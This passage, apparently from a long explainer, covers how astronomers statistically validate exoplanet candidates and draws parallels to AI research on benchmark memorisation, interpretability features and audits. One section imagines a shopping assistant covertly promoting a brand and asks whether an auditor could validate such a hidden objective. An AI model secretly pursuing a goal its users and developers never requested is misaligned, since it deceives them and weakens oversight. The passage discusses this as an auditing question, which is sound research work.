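| Binary in a triple system | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 | 2 |

The false-positive explanations add up to 6.5 out of 1,006.5, or 0.65%. This is below the usual limit of 1%, so the candidate becomes a validated planet. If the astronomers had no sharp image of the star, and five times as many background binaries were possible, the total would rise to 22.5 out of 1,022.5, or 2.2%. The candidate would then not be validated, even though the dip was the same.

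Of the 7,056 signals that vespa could process, 1,935 passed, and 1,284 of those were new planets. This more than doubled the number of confirmed Kepler planets. Another 428 candidates were probably false, with a false-positive probability above 90%. If the calculated probabilities are right, at most about 13 of the 1,284 new planets don't exist.

Morton and colleagues tested vespa on the candidates that Santerne and colleagues had investigated. The median false-positive probability was 0.004% for the real planets and 97% for the undiluted binaries, which is good evidence that the method can separate them. But the median for the three brown dwarfs was 0.26%, low enough for them to pass as planets, because vespa uses size and not mass, and a brown dwarf is about as large as a giant planet.

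The formula also has a weakness, which Morton and colleagues acknowledge. The probabilities always add up to one, so if the true cause is missing from the list, its share goes to the other explanations, and a planet can get a high probability just because the rest are even worse. They therefore added two artificial explanations for dips that are unusually box-shaped or unusually long. They gave each a prior of 0.00005, equivalent to about ten such signals among Kepler's 200,000 stars, a number they expected but had not measured. They also validated only fairly strong signals, because vespa can't determine whether a weak one comes from the instrument.

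### Validated planets that were stars

After Kepler lost its precise pointing, the telescope began a second mission called K2. In *197 Candidates and 104 Validated Planets in K2's First Five Fields* (2016), Crossfield and colleagues used vespa on its candidates. Within about a year, two other teams had shown that six of the 104 validated planets were not planets:

| Claimed planet | Calculated false-positive probability | What it was |
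|---|---|---|
| K2-78b | 0.31% | Binary near the target |
| K2-82b | 0.059% | Binary near the target |
| K2-92b | 0.12% | Binary near the target |
| K2-51b | About 0.1% | Small star |
| K2-67b | About 0.1% | Small star |
| K2-76b | About 0.01% | Small star |

Each of the 104 planets had a probability below 1% of being false, so about one false planet would have been unsurprising. Six is too many to explain by chance, and there may be more, because neither team checked the whole list. A stricter limit would hardly have helped. *Validation of small Kepler transiting planet candidates* (2017) gives a limit of 0.27% for BLENDER, a slower and more detailed validation method, and that limit would have excluded only K2-78b of the six.

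*Disproval of the validated planets K2-78b, K2-82b, and K2-92b* (Cabrera, Barros and colleagues, 2017) identified binaries near the targets. Each binary's light fell inside the area of the detector over which astronomers had added up the star's light, but outside the sharp images they had used to look for neighbours. The calculation used to validate the planets counted these companions as ruled out by the images, even though the images couldn't have shown them.

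K2-92b's dip was about 0.03% deep in the original analysis, but it grew to 0.4% when Cabrera and colleagues measured the light over a larger area. A real transit should become shallower, because a larger area takes in more light from other stars. The dip came from a faint star 15 arcseconds away with eclipses 35% deep. That star is about 4.9 magnitudes fainter than the target, so it gives 1.1% as much light, and 35% of 1.1% is about 0.4%. The smaller area had caught only a fraction of the faint star's light. K2-82b should have been easier to reject, because its light curve contained a clear second eclipse, which a planet could not have produced.

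The other three were in the right location but were too massive to be planets. Shporer, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Three statistically validated K2 transiting warm Jupiter exoplanets confirmed as low-mass stars*, measured the host stars' velocities and found swings of 9 to 13 kilometres per second, compared with the 0.056 kilometres per second produced by the planet orbiting 51 Pegasi. The companions were small stars with 9% to 16% of the Sun's mass.

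The original analysis underestimated the radii of the host stars of K2-51b and K2-67b by about 20%. A transit gives only the ratio of the companion's radius to the star's, so this error also made the companions look smaller and more like planets. Shporer and colleagues trace it to poor brightness measurements with overly small uncertainties. The first team may also have missed K2-67b's faint second eclipse because they searched for one as long as the transit, when the elongated orbit makes it last 1.7 times as long. K2-76b would have been hard to classify even with perfect inputs because it is slightly smaller than Jupiter, though 99 times as massive.

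### Kepler-452b and the missing alternative

In 2015 Jon Jenkins and colleagues announced Kepler-452b, a planet 1.6 times as wide as the Earth that orbits a Sun-like star roughly once a year. They used BLENDER to compare the planet explanation with eclipsing binaries and calculated a 99.76% probability that the planet was real, but they left instrumental false alarms out of the calculation.

Kepler had recorded only four transits of the planet, and they were weak. *Kepler's Earth-like Planets Should Not Be Confirmed Without Independent Detection* (Mullally, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) shows them beside a known false alarm from the upside-down Kepler data, and the two are hard to tell apart by eye. The paper then counts the signals of similar strength with periods between 200 and 500 days. The software had flagged 3,341 of these, and the Robovetter had rejected 3,274 as noise and kept 67.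 The Robovetter caught 98.3% of false alarms in the planet-free data, which implies that about 56 of the 67 remaining signals are also noise and only about 11, or 16%, come from a real dip in starlight.

Thompson and colleagues' estimate of 37% for almost the same group rests on a catch rate only half a percentage point higher.

Mullally and colleagues also tried to make the best case for the planet by counting only signals that came from Sun-like stars and that the Robovetter scored at least as highly as Kepler-452b. This raised their figure from 16% to 92%, but it left only nine candidates, and one more or one fewer misclassified false alarm would have changed the figure by 8 points. *Re-Evaluating Small Long-Period Confirmed Planets From Kepler* (2019) estimates that for signals like this one, false alarms are 0.86 times as common as planets. That makes the odds in favour of Kepler-452b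 about 360 times lower than in the original analysis, or only slightly better than even. The planet may well exist, but nobody can validate it at the 99% level from Kepler's data.

Another popular argument also overlooks instrumental false alarms. In 2014 astronomers validated 851 Kepler planets because their stars had several candidates each. Binaries fall near target stars more or less at random, so two near the same target would be a rare coincidence, whereas stars with one planet often have others. Mullally and colleagues point out that instrumental false alarms, unlike binaries, concentrate in bad parts of the detector and on certain kinds of star, so a star with one false alarm is more likely to have another.

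### Newer tools for TESS candidates

Blending is worse for TESS than for Kepler because each TESS pixel covers about 28 times as much sky. TRICERATOPS, the most widely used validation program for TESS, therefore checks every catalogued star near the target as a possible source of the dip, the step missing for K2-92b. It calculates the total false-positive probability and the probability that the signal comes from a known neighbour. *From Earths to Super-Earths* (2025) requires these to be below 1.5% and 0.1%, respectively. It uses an extended version, TRICERATOPS+, which also includes measurements from ground telescopes in several colours. These measurements help because the telescopes resolve finer detail than TESS, and the dip from a blended binary often differs in depth between colours.

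The program estimates its probabilities from random samples, so a single run can be misleading. *Validation and Physical Characterization of Seven TESS Exoplanets* (2026) therefore reports averages across runs, such as 0.84% for the candidate TOI-2392.03.

Collier, Giacalone and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of High-Resolution Imaging on Statistical Validation*, measured how much validation depends on follow-up images. They ran TRICERATOPS on 443 candidates and validated 64 new planets. They then repeated the calculation for 68 validated planets, leaving out their high-resolution images. Without the images, 72% failed validation, including every planet smaller than 1.7 Earth radii, so a small planet's status can depend on whether anyone has imaged its star.

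Another program, RAVEN, uses machine learning. Hadjigeorghiou, Armstrong and colleagues (*RAVEN*, 2025) trained it on hundreds of thousands of simulated planets and impostors inserted into real TESS data. It covers eight kinds of astrophysical impostor and has another class for stellar variability and instrument noise, built from real false detections. It doesn't validate anything larger than 8 Earth radii, which excludes objects like K2-76b. In a test on 1,361 TESS candidates that astronomers had already classified, 97% of the candidates to which RAVEN gave more than a 90% probability of being a planet were planets, but it missed a third of the real planets. *Automatic search for transiting planets in TESS-SPOC FFIs with RAVEN* (2026) reports over 100 newly validated planets.

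RAVEN validates a candidate only if the planet has a probability above 99% against each of eight false-positive scenarios separately. Hadjigeorghiou and colleagues call this conservative, but the eight small chances can add up. If each scenario were 1/99 as probable as the planet, together they would be 8/99 as probable, and the total chance of a false positive would be 7.5%. This worst case is probably rare, but the older rule of adding up the probabilities of the alternatives guards against it.

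### Has the model memorised the test?

Researchers face a similar problem when they ask whether an AI model has memorised a benchmark. If the test questions were in its training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. A common check is to give the model the first part of a question and see whether it can reproduce the rest. If it can, the obvious alternative explanation to memorisation is that the rest was easy to guess.

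In *How Much Is Left Matters* (November 2026), Anand measured how often this happens. Anand gave seven downloadable models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem in MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. One rule flagged a problem if the model's continuation matched the real ending exactly. A looser rule required a score of at least 0.75 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

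Short endings caused most of the flags. With 60% of the problem given, the looser rule flagged Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of problems with at most eight words left, but on 5.5% of those with at least 25 words left. The flag rate for every other model family fell to zero on the long endings.

Anand also tried the test on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Half came from the 2026 contest, which took place after all seven models had been trained, so they can't have memorised it. With 80% of each 2026 problem given, even the exact rule flagged 6.2% of cases. With 40% or 60% given, it produced no false flags. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left to guess when 80% is given.

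One might suspect stock phrases, but these explained only 21% of the flags on MATH-500, less than the 30% that Anand had predicted in advance. More often, the start of a particular problem determined how it would end. The remedy was therefore to see whether other models could finish the same problem. Anand kept a flag only if the median score of models from other families was below 0.5:

| Model | Flagged (looser rule, 60% given) | Still flagged after the comparison |
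|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.6% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 14.6% | 5.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 9.4% | 1.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 8.0% | 1.6% |

The comparison removed most flags for six of the seven models and half of them for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its remaining flags were about the same whether Anand gave it 40%, 60% or 80% of the problem. Guessing should have become easier as the ending got shorter, so this stability favours memory over guessing as the explanation.

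The comparison would also remove real memories that several model families share, which is a serious limitation for a benchmark as widely copied as MATH-500. A low result is also weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was made by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word in an earlier study. The newer model shows almost no such recall. Anand suggests that it may have kept the benefit of having seen the problems while losing the ability to recite them, but the experiment can't establish this.

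### Phantom evidence

In July 2026 Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, put the general principle in terms of a ratio:

strength of evidence = chance of the result if the claim is true / chance of the result if the claim is false

This is the ratio s/a from the odds formula for detections. Since s can't exceed one, a result can be strong evidence only if a is small. If s and a are equal, the result leaves the probability of the claim at the base rate.

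Their main example is software that reconstructs what a person is looking at from a brain scan. The software uses an image generator, which produces realistic pictures whatever the input. Suppose 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, and so do 90% of those that contain nothing from the brain. Realism then has a likelihood ratio of 1.06. Now suppose the same reconstructions are used to pick out the picture the person saw from 100 candidates. A genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and an empty one 1% of the time, which gives a ratio of 90.

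"Phantom evidence" is the gap between how strong evidence seems and how strong it is. Kamitani and Shirakawa illustrate it with a system that appears to choose among a million possible outputs but in practice produces one of about 50. An observer thinks a convincing result had a one-in-a-million chance of being a coincidence, when the chance was one in 50. If true claims produce a convincing result 90% of the time, she believes the result is 900,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, when the ratio is 45. If the researchers also tried 20 independent analyses and reported the best, the chance of a convincing result from a false claim rises to 1 − (49/50)²⁰, or 33%, and the ratio falls to 2.7. With a base rate of 1%, the observer would be 99.99% sure of a claim that has less than a 3% chance of being true.

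The arithmetic is ordinary probability theory, and Kamitani and Shirakawa trace the idea back to Francis Bacon. They demand that researchers measure the denominator by running the whole procedure on cases where the claim is false, such as planet-free data or a network with random weights.

A claim can be false in many ways, though, and the bottom of the fraction is an average over all of them, weighted by how common each is:

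chance of the result if the claim is false = w₁ × (chance under alternative 1) + w₂ × (chance under alternative 2) + …

A random network measures one term in the denominator. AIME problems measure another, but only approximately, because the endings of MATH-500 problems may be easier or harder to guess. Kepler-452b had a strong ratio against binaries but a poor one against noise, which mattered more because it was so common. As in statistical validation, researchers therefore can't measure the whole denominator until they have listed the alternatives and have some idea of their weights.

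### Could anyone validate a hidden objective?

A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues without its users or developers having requested or noticed it. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends one brand in 70% of conversations, while comparable models do so in 30%, and an auditor claims that the assistant has a hidden objective of promoting that brand.

She can list alternative explanations. The assistant's training data may have contained more praise for the brand. Fine-tuning may have rewarded confident answers, and the model may be most confident about familiar names. Her prompts may describe needs that the brand happens to meet, or she may have checked 200 brands and reported the most striking one. She can test each of these, for example by rewriting the prompts or changing the brand's name.

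Anand can't show that the list of alternative explanations is complete. Astronomers know a great deal about what can dim a star, yet different analyses still left out grazing binaries, distant neighbours and instrument noise. Nobody has a comparable theory of what can make a neural network favour a brand. Anand's remedy of comparing model families would catch causes that all models share, but it would also clear a model if all the others shared its hidden objective.

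Explanations of an AI system's behavior can also overlap. The validation formula needs explanations that exclude each other, which works for a dip because it usually comes from either a planet or a binary. But an assistant might have acquired a real objective to promote a brand because its training data praised that brand, so both explanations would be true. The auditor would have to define the objective by something that a habit lacks, such as finding new ways to promote the brand when the usual one is blocked.

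The base rate is even harder to estimate. The first estimates for Kepler came from models of the galaxy, which predicted a false-positive rate for giant candidates about a third of what Santerne and colleagues later measured. The rate also depends heavily on the kind of candidate. In Morton and colleagues' results, the average false-positive probability was 84% for candidates larger than 15 Earth radii and 7% for those smaller than 2. A single rate for "AI models" would probably hide differences just as large, for example between a model trained to please users and one trained to win at trading.

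An auditor without a base rate can still work out what it would have to be. To make a claim 99% probable, the ratio multiplied by the prior odds must reach 99:

| Strength of evidence | Base rate needed for 99% |
|---|---|
| 90 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1% |

A ratio of 90 would be impressive for an audit, but it would validate a hidden objective only if more than half of such models had one. A ratio of 10,000 requires a false-positive rate no higher than one in 10,000. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, the auditor would have to test about 30,000 models known to have no hidden objective and get no false positives. She could more realistically publish the ratio for each alternative she has tested and let readers supply their own base rate.

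## Confirmation by independent instruments and by intervention

A list of alternative explanations covers only the mistakes somebody has thought of. A second measurement can also expose mistakes nobody has thought of, unless they affect both measurements. Astronomers have announced planets around Barnard's Star several times, and whether each claim held up depended largely on what its measurements had in common.

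Barnard's Star is a small, dim red star 1.8 parsecs (6 light-years) away. Only the Alpha Centauri system is closer to the Sun.

### Planets from a telescope lens

In April 1963, Peter van de Kamp of Swarthmore College announced that a planet 1.6 times as massive as Jupiter orbits Barnard's Star. He used astrometry, measuring the star's position on the sky to look for a small side-to-side wobble. According to Scientific American's *50 Years Ago an Astronomer Discovered the First Unambiguous Exoplanet*, he had almost 50 years of observations on thousands of photographic plates. No other astronomer could match that record, which may be why the claim lasted as long as it did.

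About ten years later his colleague John Hershey found that changes to the lens of the college's telescope had caused sudden small shifts in the measured positions of several stars. A planet moves only its own star, so shifts that affect several stars at once must come from the telescope. In 1978 Wulff Heintz, who had succeeded van de Kamp as director of the observatory, concluded that the optics had caused the wobble of Barnard's Star too. Jieun Choi and colleagues settled the matter in 2013 with decades of radial velocities from two other observatories, which showed no sign of the planets.

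Van de Kamp's group had also reported companions around two other nearby stars, 61 Cygni and Lalande 21185. Much of the data behind the three claims came through the same lens, so they supported one another less than they may have seemed to. False claims also came from outside Van de Kamp's college. *On the Exoplanet Yield of Gaia Astrometry* (2025) cites nine papers, published between 1938 and 2009, as examples of ground-based astrometric planet claims that proved spurious.

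### Seven instruments that shared a star

In 2018 a large collaboration announced another planet around Barnard's Star, a super-Earth with a 233-day orbit. The evidence was over 700 velocities recorded by seven instruments over 23 years, so a single bad lens couldn't explain the signal.

Jack Lubin and colleagues disputed the planet in 2021, using the older data and new velocities from the Habitable-Zone Planet Finder in Texas. As Bell (2021), in *UCI-led team challenges existence of recently proposed exoplanet at Barnard's star*, reports, they thought the signal was an alias of the star's rotation, which takes about 145 days. An alias is a false period that the observing times create, like the second peak at 0.762 days for Alpha Centauri B. Here the gaps recur every year instead of every day, so the two frequencies differ by one cycle per year:

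1 / false period = 1 / rotation period − 1 / 365 days

A rotation period of 145 days gives 241 days, and 142 days, a later estimate, gives 232.

Lubin's team compared three models: a planet alone, a planet with stellar activity, and activity alone. The model with activity alone fitted best. They also found that the signal was strong around the middle of the 23 years and weak at other times, whereas a planet's signal would stay equally strong throughout.

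Using seven instruments didn't prevent the false positive because they all observed the same rotating star, with the same yearly gaps in the data. HD 26965's 42-day signal appeared in data from four spectrographs, and it too probably came from stellar activity.

### Four planets smaller than the Earth

In 2024 González Hernández and colleagues reported four new signals from Barnard's Star, found with ESPRESSO, a spectrograph on the Very Large Telescope in Chile. The signals had periods between 2.3 and 6.7 days. Their semi-amplitudes, between 20 and 47 centimetres per second, were among the smallest anyone had claimed. The team was confident enough to call one of the signals a planet, Barnard b, but left the other three as candidates.

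A group in Chicago was meanwhile observing the star with a different spectrograph, MAROON-X, on the Gemini North telescope in Hawaii. In *Four sub-Earth planets orbiting Barnard's Star from MAROON-X and ESPRESSO*, Basant, Luque and colleagues (2025) analysed 112 of the group's velocity measurements from 2021 to 2023. They fitted the star's activity, searched the residuals for a peak, added a planet at the peak's period, refitted everything and searched again.

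They accepted a planet if it raised the natural logarithm of the evidence by more than 5. A rise of 5 means a Bayes factor of e⁵, or 148, which is practically the usual threshold of 150. The planets' letters follow the order of their naming:

| Planet added | Period | Rise in log evidence, MAROON-X alone | Rise, both instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 3.15 days | 8.9 | 26.8 |
| d | 2.34 days | 8.5 | 22.7 |
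| c | 4.12 days | 18.5 | 37.5 |
| e | 6.74 days | −0.9 | 7.2 |

MAROON-X alone was therefore enough to confirm b, c and d. The semi-amplitudes agreed with the ESPRESSO values to within 1.5 standard errors. Adding the third planet to the model raised the evidence more than adding the second, probably because each signal acts as extra noise until the model includes it.

Planet e is less secure. The MAROON-X data alone did not justify adding it, although they showed some power near its period. It passed the rule only when Basant and colleagues combined the two sets of velocities, which gave a semi-amplitude of 22 ± 4 centimetres per second and a Bayes factor of about 1,300. The logarithm of the evidence also varied between −328.7 and −320.3 across ten runs of the four-planet model. Basant and colleagues used the median, −325.6, but the lowest run would have given a rise of only 4.1, too small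 for planet e to pass.

### What a second spectrograph rules out

MAROON-X and ESPRESSO differ in their telescopes, sites, calibration and wavelength range, and the two teams used different software to extract the velocities. For an instrument fault to explain the three planets, both instruments would need faults with the same three periods and similar strengths, which is hard to believe. A chance noise peak is also unlikely to recur at the same period in new data.

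But a second spectrograph also records changes in the star itself. The two instruments observed Barnard's Star during the same years, so any spots would have affected both. The analyses weren't fully independent either, since Basant and colleagues took the type of activity model and the estimate of the rotation period from the ESPRESSO paper.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a second instrument would detect a real planet 95% of the time. It would repeat the first instrument's fault 1% of the time, and a signal from the star 95% of the time. If instrument faults and stellar signals are equally common among false planets, the strength of a repeat detection is

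0.95 / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 2

So a detection by the second instrument only doubles the odds that there is a planet. If the star caused just 1% of the false positives, the same detection would multiply the odds by 49.

The case for Barnard's planets is probably closer to the second figure, because it is hard to see how the star could produce such short periods. Stellar activity usually produces signals at the rotation period or a simple fraction of it, and the planetary period of 3.15 days is about a forty-fifth of the star's 142-day rotation.

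Basant and colleagues also simulated whether four planets so close together could stay in stable orbits. With the best-fitting orbits, which are slightly elongated, the system became unstable within 2,000 years. With circular orbits, which fit the velocities almost as well, it stayed stable for a billion orbits of the innermost planet, or about 6 million years. That is still a small part of the life of the star, which is thought to be 10 billion years old. The simulations therefore remove an objection to the planets' existence without adding much evidence for it.

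### A different physical effect

A transit would be much better evidence than a third set of velocities. It would have to recur with the same period as the velocity signal and occur when the star changes from moving away from us to moving towards us. Starspots can change both a star's velocity and its brightness, but they dim it gradually over days rather than for an hour or so. An eclipsing binary in the background can cause a dip that short, but it would match the velocities of the star in front only by chance. The 3.2-day velocity signal of TOI-178 had a matching transit.

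Astronomers have looked for transits of Barnard b in TESS data and found none. This is very weak evidence against the planet, because the star is about a fifth as wide as the Sun and only about 4% of randomly tilted orbits at the planet's distance would produce a transit. If a coincidental match has a chance of one in 10,000, finding a transit would have multiplied the odds of a planet by 400, while not finding one multiplies them by 0.96.

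Astrometry can also check a detection, because an orbit that moves a star towards and away from us usually also moves it from side to side. Starspots distort measurements of a star's position much less than measurements of its velocity. Jupiter moves the Sun by slightly more than the Sun's radius, whereas a dark spot covering 0.1% of the Sun's disc can shift the Sun's centre of light by about 0.1% of that radius. The same spot could change the measured velocity by up to about 2 metres per second, a sixth of Jupiter's effect.

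### The new Gaia data

The European Space Agency's Gaia space telescope measured the positions of stars for over a decade. Its fourth data release, which came out on 2 December 2026, covers five and a half years. According to the Max Planck Institute for Astronomy's *A Bonanza for Astronomy* (2026), it includes all the individual measurements for the first time. Astronomers can therefore look for orbits themselves instead of relying on the ones Gaia's scientists fitted.

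Gaia's measurements are not precise enough to test for the four planets of Barnard's Star. Barnard b has at least 0.3 Earth masses and orbits at 0.023 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun, so it should move the star by about 0.07 millionths of an arcsecond. Gaia's best positions are uncertain by tens of millionths of an arcsecond.

For giant planets on wider orbits, Gaia does provide the test. Cowing (2026), in *Gaia Data Release 4*, reprints a summary by Johannes Sahlmann and colleagues, who fitted 150,830 orbits. Roughly 1% are compatible with planets, including many around stars already known to have giant planets. For those stars, the sideways motion supports the earlier detection in a way that more velocities could not. It can also reveal the orbit's tilt, which turns a minimum mass into a true mass. *Joint RV-Astrometric Analysis of two-planet system HD 65216* (2026) explains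 that Gaia will
set an upper limit on the two planets' masses if it finds no significant wobble in the star, and will improve the mass estimates if it finds one. But the outer planet takes about 19 years to orbit, so this release covers only part of its orbit.

A new Gaia candidate without velocities is much weaker. Gaia often sees two close stars as one point and measures their combined centre of light. This moves by

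shift = distance between the stars × (second star's share of the mass − its share of the light)

A planet has a tiny share of its system's mass and emits almost none of the light. If the companion is instead a star with 49.5% of the mass and 49.4% of the light, the difference between the two shares is 0.1%, about the same as for Jupiter and the Sun. *Preparing for the Gaia DR4 Epochalypse* (2026) predicts that such pairs will be the main astrophysical false positive. A spectrograph can often expose them, because two stars produce two sets of spectral lines that move in opposite directions.

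Astronomers have already tried this on candidates from Gaia's previous release. GeekRadar's *Gaia's new catalogue looks for planets in the wobble of stars* (2026) describes a follow-up of 28 promising stars. Of these, 21 were binaries, one had a planet, one had a brown dwarf, and five needed more data. Astronomers can't apply that rate to the new catalogue because the 28 were a selected group, but the result is a good reason to wait for velocity measurements.

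GeekRadar mentions that the new release also includes orbits fitted with the help of velocities. Such a joint fit is the best way to measure a planet's mass, but it is a poor check on whether the planet exists. If an astronomer uses a period from the velocities in the astrometric fit, she can't count the matching periods as independent confirmation. She has to fit the velocities and the astrometry separately first.

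Gaia also measures brightness. Cowing's second *Gaia Data Release 4* article (2026) reprints a summary by Avraham Binnenfeld and colleagues, who found 362 new transit candidates. TESS data show repeated dips for 155 of them, and for 52 the two telescopes' periods agree within 0.1%. That agreement makes a fault in Gaia an unlikely explanation for the 52, but it doesn't rule out a background binary, which would dim in both telescopes' data.

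### What counts as a second instrument for AI

A researcher who finds a feature in an AI model can repeat the work in several ways, and each protects against different mistakes:

| What she changes | What this can expose | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| The random seed of her tool | Accidents of one training run | Artefacts of the tool's design or training text |
| The dataset | Quirks of the original prompts | A confound that both datasets share |
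| The model | Quirks of one model | Patterns that come from the text itself |
| The type of measurement | Errors that affect only one type | Causes that affect both types |

Testing a second model differs from using a second telescope because two telescopes can observe the same star, while a second model is a different object. If a deception feature appears in one model and not in the other, both results may be correct.

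Retraining a sparse autoencoder with a new seed, which sets the random weights from which training starts, is closer to building a second spectrograph to the same plans. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the seed. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, had only 30% of their features in common across seeds. Agreement was worse for TopK autoencoders, which allow a fixed number of active features at a time, than for an older design that penalises the total strength of the active features.

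The other 70% of the features may still be real, because a model might contain more features than one autoencoder can hold, so that each run finds a different selection. If all the features were real and equally easy to find, an overlap of 30% would imply a total of 131,000 / 0.3, or about 437,000. The low overlap also means that failing to find a feature is weak evidence that the model lacks it. An auditor who finds no deception feature with one seed might have found one with another.

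Song and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in a later paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They paired features from different runs and measured how similar their directions were, where 1 means identical. With suitable design choices, TopK autoencoders trained on a language model reached an average of 0.80. This is hard to compare with the earlier result, which is the share of features that match rather than an average over all pairs. Both results are consistent with many features depending on the seed.

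High agreement between seeds wouldn't rule out a false positive either. Every seed might find the same bridge feature in a network with random weights, and the crosscoder penalty could make shared concepts look unique to a chat model whatever the seed. To catch these errors, a researcher needs a different type of measurement. The most useful is intervention, which means changing the supposed feature and checking whether the model's output changes as it should.

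### Twenty false mappings

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, a study from October 2026, compared ordinary descriptive tests with interventions. One experiment tested whether two Pythia language models represent text in corresponding ways. The researchers fitted a mapping, W, from one model's activations to the other's, scored it on new text in two ways, and accepted it if either score exceeded 0.5.

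One score, R², measures how well the mapping predicts the second model's activations. The other, linear CKA, is a popular measure of similarity between networks:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables of the two models' activations on the same inputs, with the averages removed, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The mapping W doesn't appear in the formula, so CKA can't show whether W is right.

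The researchers made five false mappings for each of four pairs of model layers, for example by rotating the real mapping at random or by shuffling which inputs belonged together before fitting. The descriptive test accepted 12 of the 20. Random rotation lowered the typical R² from 0.82 to −0.96, but CKA stayed at 0.61.

For the intervention, they changed the first model's activations at one position in a text, converted that change with the mapping, and added the result to the second model. If the mapping is right, both models' predictions should shift in similar ways. The typical correlation between the shifts was 0.80 for real mappings and close to zero for false ones. With a threshold of 0.2, the intervention rejected all 20 false mappings and accepted all four real ones. The results were similar for models of proteins, where the descriptive test accepted 12 of 15 false mappings and the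 intervention rejected all 15.

The figure of 12 out of 20 overstates how badly descriptive tests perform in general. CKA caused nearly all the false acceptances, and R² alone would have accepted only two of the 20. The figure also depends on which false mappings the researchers chose. Their first set was too easy and produced no false acceptances, so they replaced it with harder ones.

One of the five types used a network with random weights, and the descriptive test rejected it all four times. A researcher who relied on that baseline alone would have concluded that the test worked.

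### Features that pass the label test

The study's other main experiment had almost the opposite result, with a descriptive test that rejected every false case but still accepted many doubtful ones. The researchers trained four TopK autoencoders on two small Pythia models and named each feature after the next word (or part of a word) that it best predicted. The score was

enrichment = how often the word comes next when the feature is active / how often it comes next overall

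A feature passed if its enrichment was above 4. The researchers tried 16 null features, such as random directions and real features with their numbers scrambled, and the test rejected all of them. But none scored above 1.2, while the real features used to make some of them scored between 137 and 187. The researchers say this set is a weak test.

They then took the 150 most enriched features from each autoencoder and tested them by ablation on text that they hadn't used to choose the names. They subtracted the feature's contribution and measured how much worse the model's predictions became, both where the named word came next and elsewhere. The test statistic was

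S = (harm where the word comes next − harm elsewhere) / standard error of the difference

Ablation supported a feature's name if S was above 1.96 and predictions of the word got worse. For comparison, the researchers also ablated differently named features that were active about as often and as strongly.

Of the 600 features, 405 had enough data and a suitable comparison. Ablation supported the names of 45% of them, against 0.5% of the comparison features. A high enrichment score is therefore evidence about what a feature does, because removing an active comparison feature almost never produced the specific effect. But more than half of the names that had passed the label test had no support from ablation.

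The researchers had fixed their main measure and their conditions for withdrawing the claim before the first comparison with matched features. That run gave 46% and 7%. They then made several changes, including splitting the data three ways and naming features after the next word instead of the current one. Because these changes came after a result, the final comparison isn't a clean preregistered test, though the main figure hardly changed. They also trained only one autoencoder for each layer, and used the TopK design that Paulo and Belrose had found to depend more on the seed.

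### When ablation misleads

The remaining 55% of the names aren't necessarily wrong, since ablation can miss real effects. One reason is redundancy. If either of two pathways is enough for a model to predict "Paris", a researcher who removes them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. She has to remove both together. The smaller autoencoders in the study had 6,144 features each, which makes almost 19 million pairs to test, and there could be three or more redundant pathways.

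Ablation can also be too insensitive. A small effect passes the test only if the word occurs often enough to reduce the standard error, and halving the smallest detectable effect takes roughly four times as many examples. Another 191 of the 600 features couldn't be tested because their words were too rare in the last part of the data. For 118 of these, the word was the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in a single article and never in the text for the ablation test. If the researchers had counted the untestable features as failures, the support would have fallen from 45% to 31%.

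To measure ablation's sensitivity, they calculated directions that should strongly affect each word and removed those instead. On the smaller model, ablation detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the ordinary features. If it was equally sensitive to both, about 44% of the ordinary features had the expected effect. The true share could be higher, because the calculated directions were designed to have strong effects and ablation may miss weaker ones more often.

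The check failed on the larger model. At one layer, removing the calculated direction harmed the intended prediction more than other predictions in only 7% of cases. The same ablation test supported 42% of the ordinary features at that layer, so the calculated directions were probably at fault, and the test's sensitivity on that model is unknown.

The researchers also switched features on where they were normally inactive, and 65% made the named word more likely, including 100 that had failed the ablation test. In total, 70% passed at least one of the two tests. That total should be treated with some caution because the researchers didn't switch on any comparison features, so the activation test's false-positive rate is unknown.

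Interventions can produce false positives too. In an earlier version of the mapping experiment, the researchers replaced the activations at every position in the text with a single average. This pushed both models towards the same common words, so their predictions shifted together whether or not the mapping was right. A control made from random words scored 0.70, while the real mapping scored 0.39. Changing one position at a time removed most of this shared response, and the real mappings then scored higher than the false ones.

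## Blind tests with planted planets and planted behaviours

To count a method's mistakes, researchers need data for which they already know the right answer. Planet-free data can reveal false alarms but not how many real planets a method misses. If researchers also plant signals of known size, they can measure the method's sensitivity as well as its false-positive rate. The analyst should work blind, since one who knows about a planet with a 33-day orbit can keep adjusting her noise model until the planet appears.

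### The radial-velocity fitting challenge

Nobody could say which of the eleven teams that disagreed about HD 26965 were right. Xavier Dumusque, who led the team that announced Alpha Centauri Bb, had avoided this problem in an earlier contest by simulating most of the data. Eight teams searched that data for planets between October 2014 and June 2015.

In *Radial Velocity Fitting Challenge. I*, Dumusque (2016) simulated stellar velocities, starting with real velocities of the quiet star Tau Ceti that the HARPS spectrograph had measured about once a minute over six nights. He worked out how strongly these velocities varied at each frequency and fitted a smooth curve with separate terms for convection, pressure waves and instrument noise. He then gave every frequency a random phase and converted the curve back into velocities, which produced fluctuations like Tau Ceti's at any observing times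 he chose. Six nights are too short to show the effects of rotation, so he simulated spots and bright regions separately, using what astronomers know about the Sun's. He also calculated the matching changes in the activity indicators.

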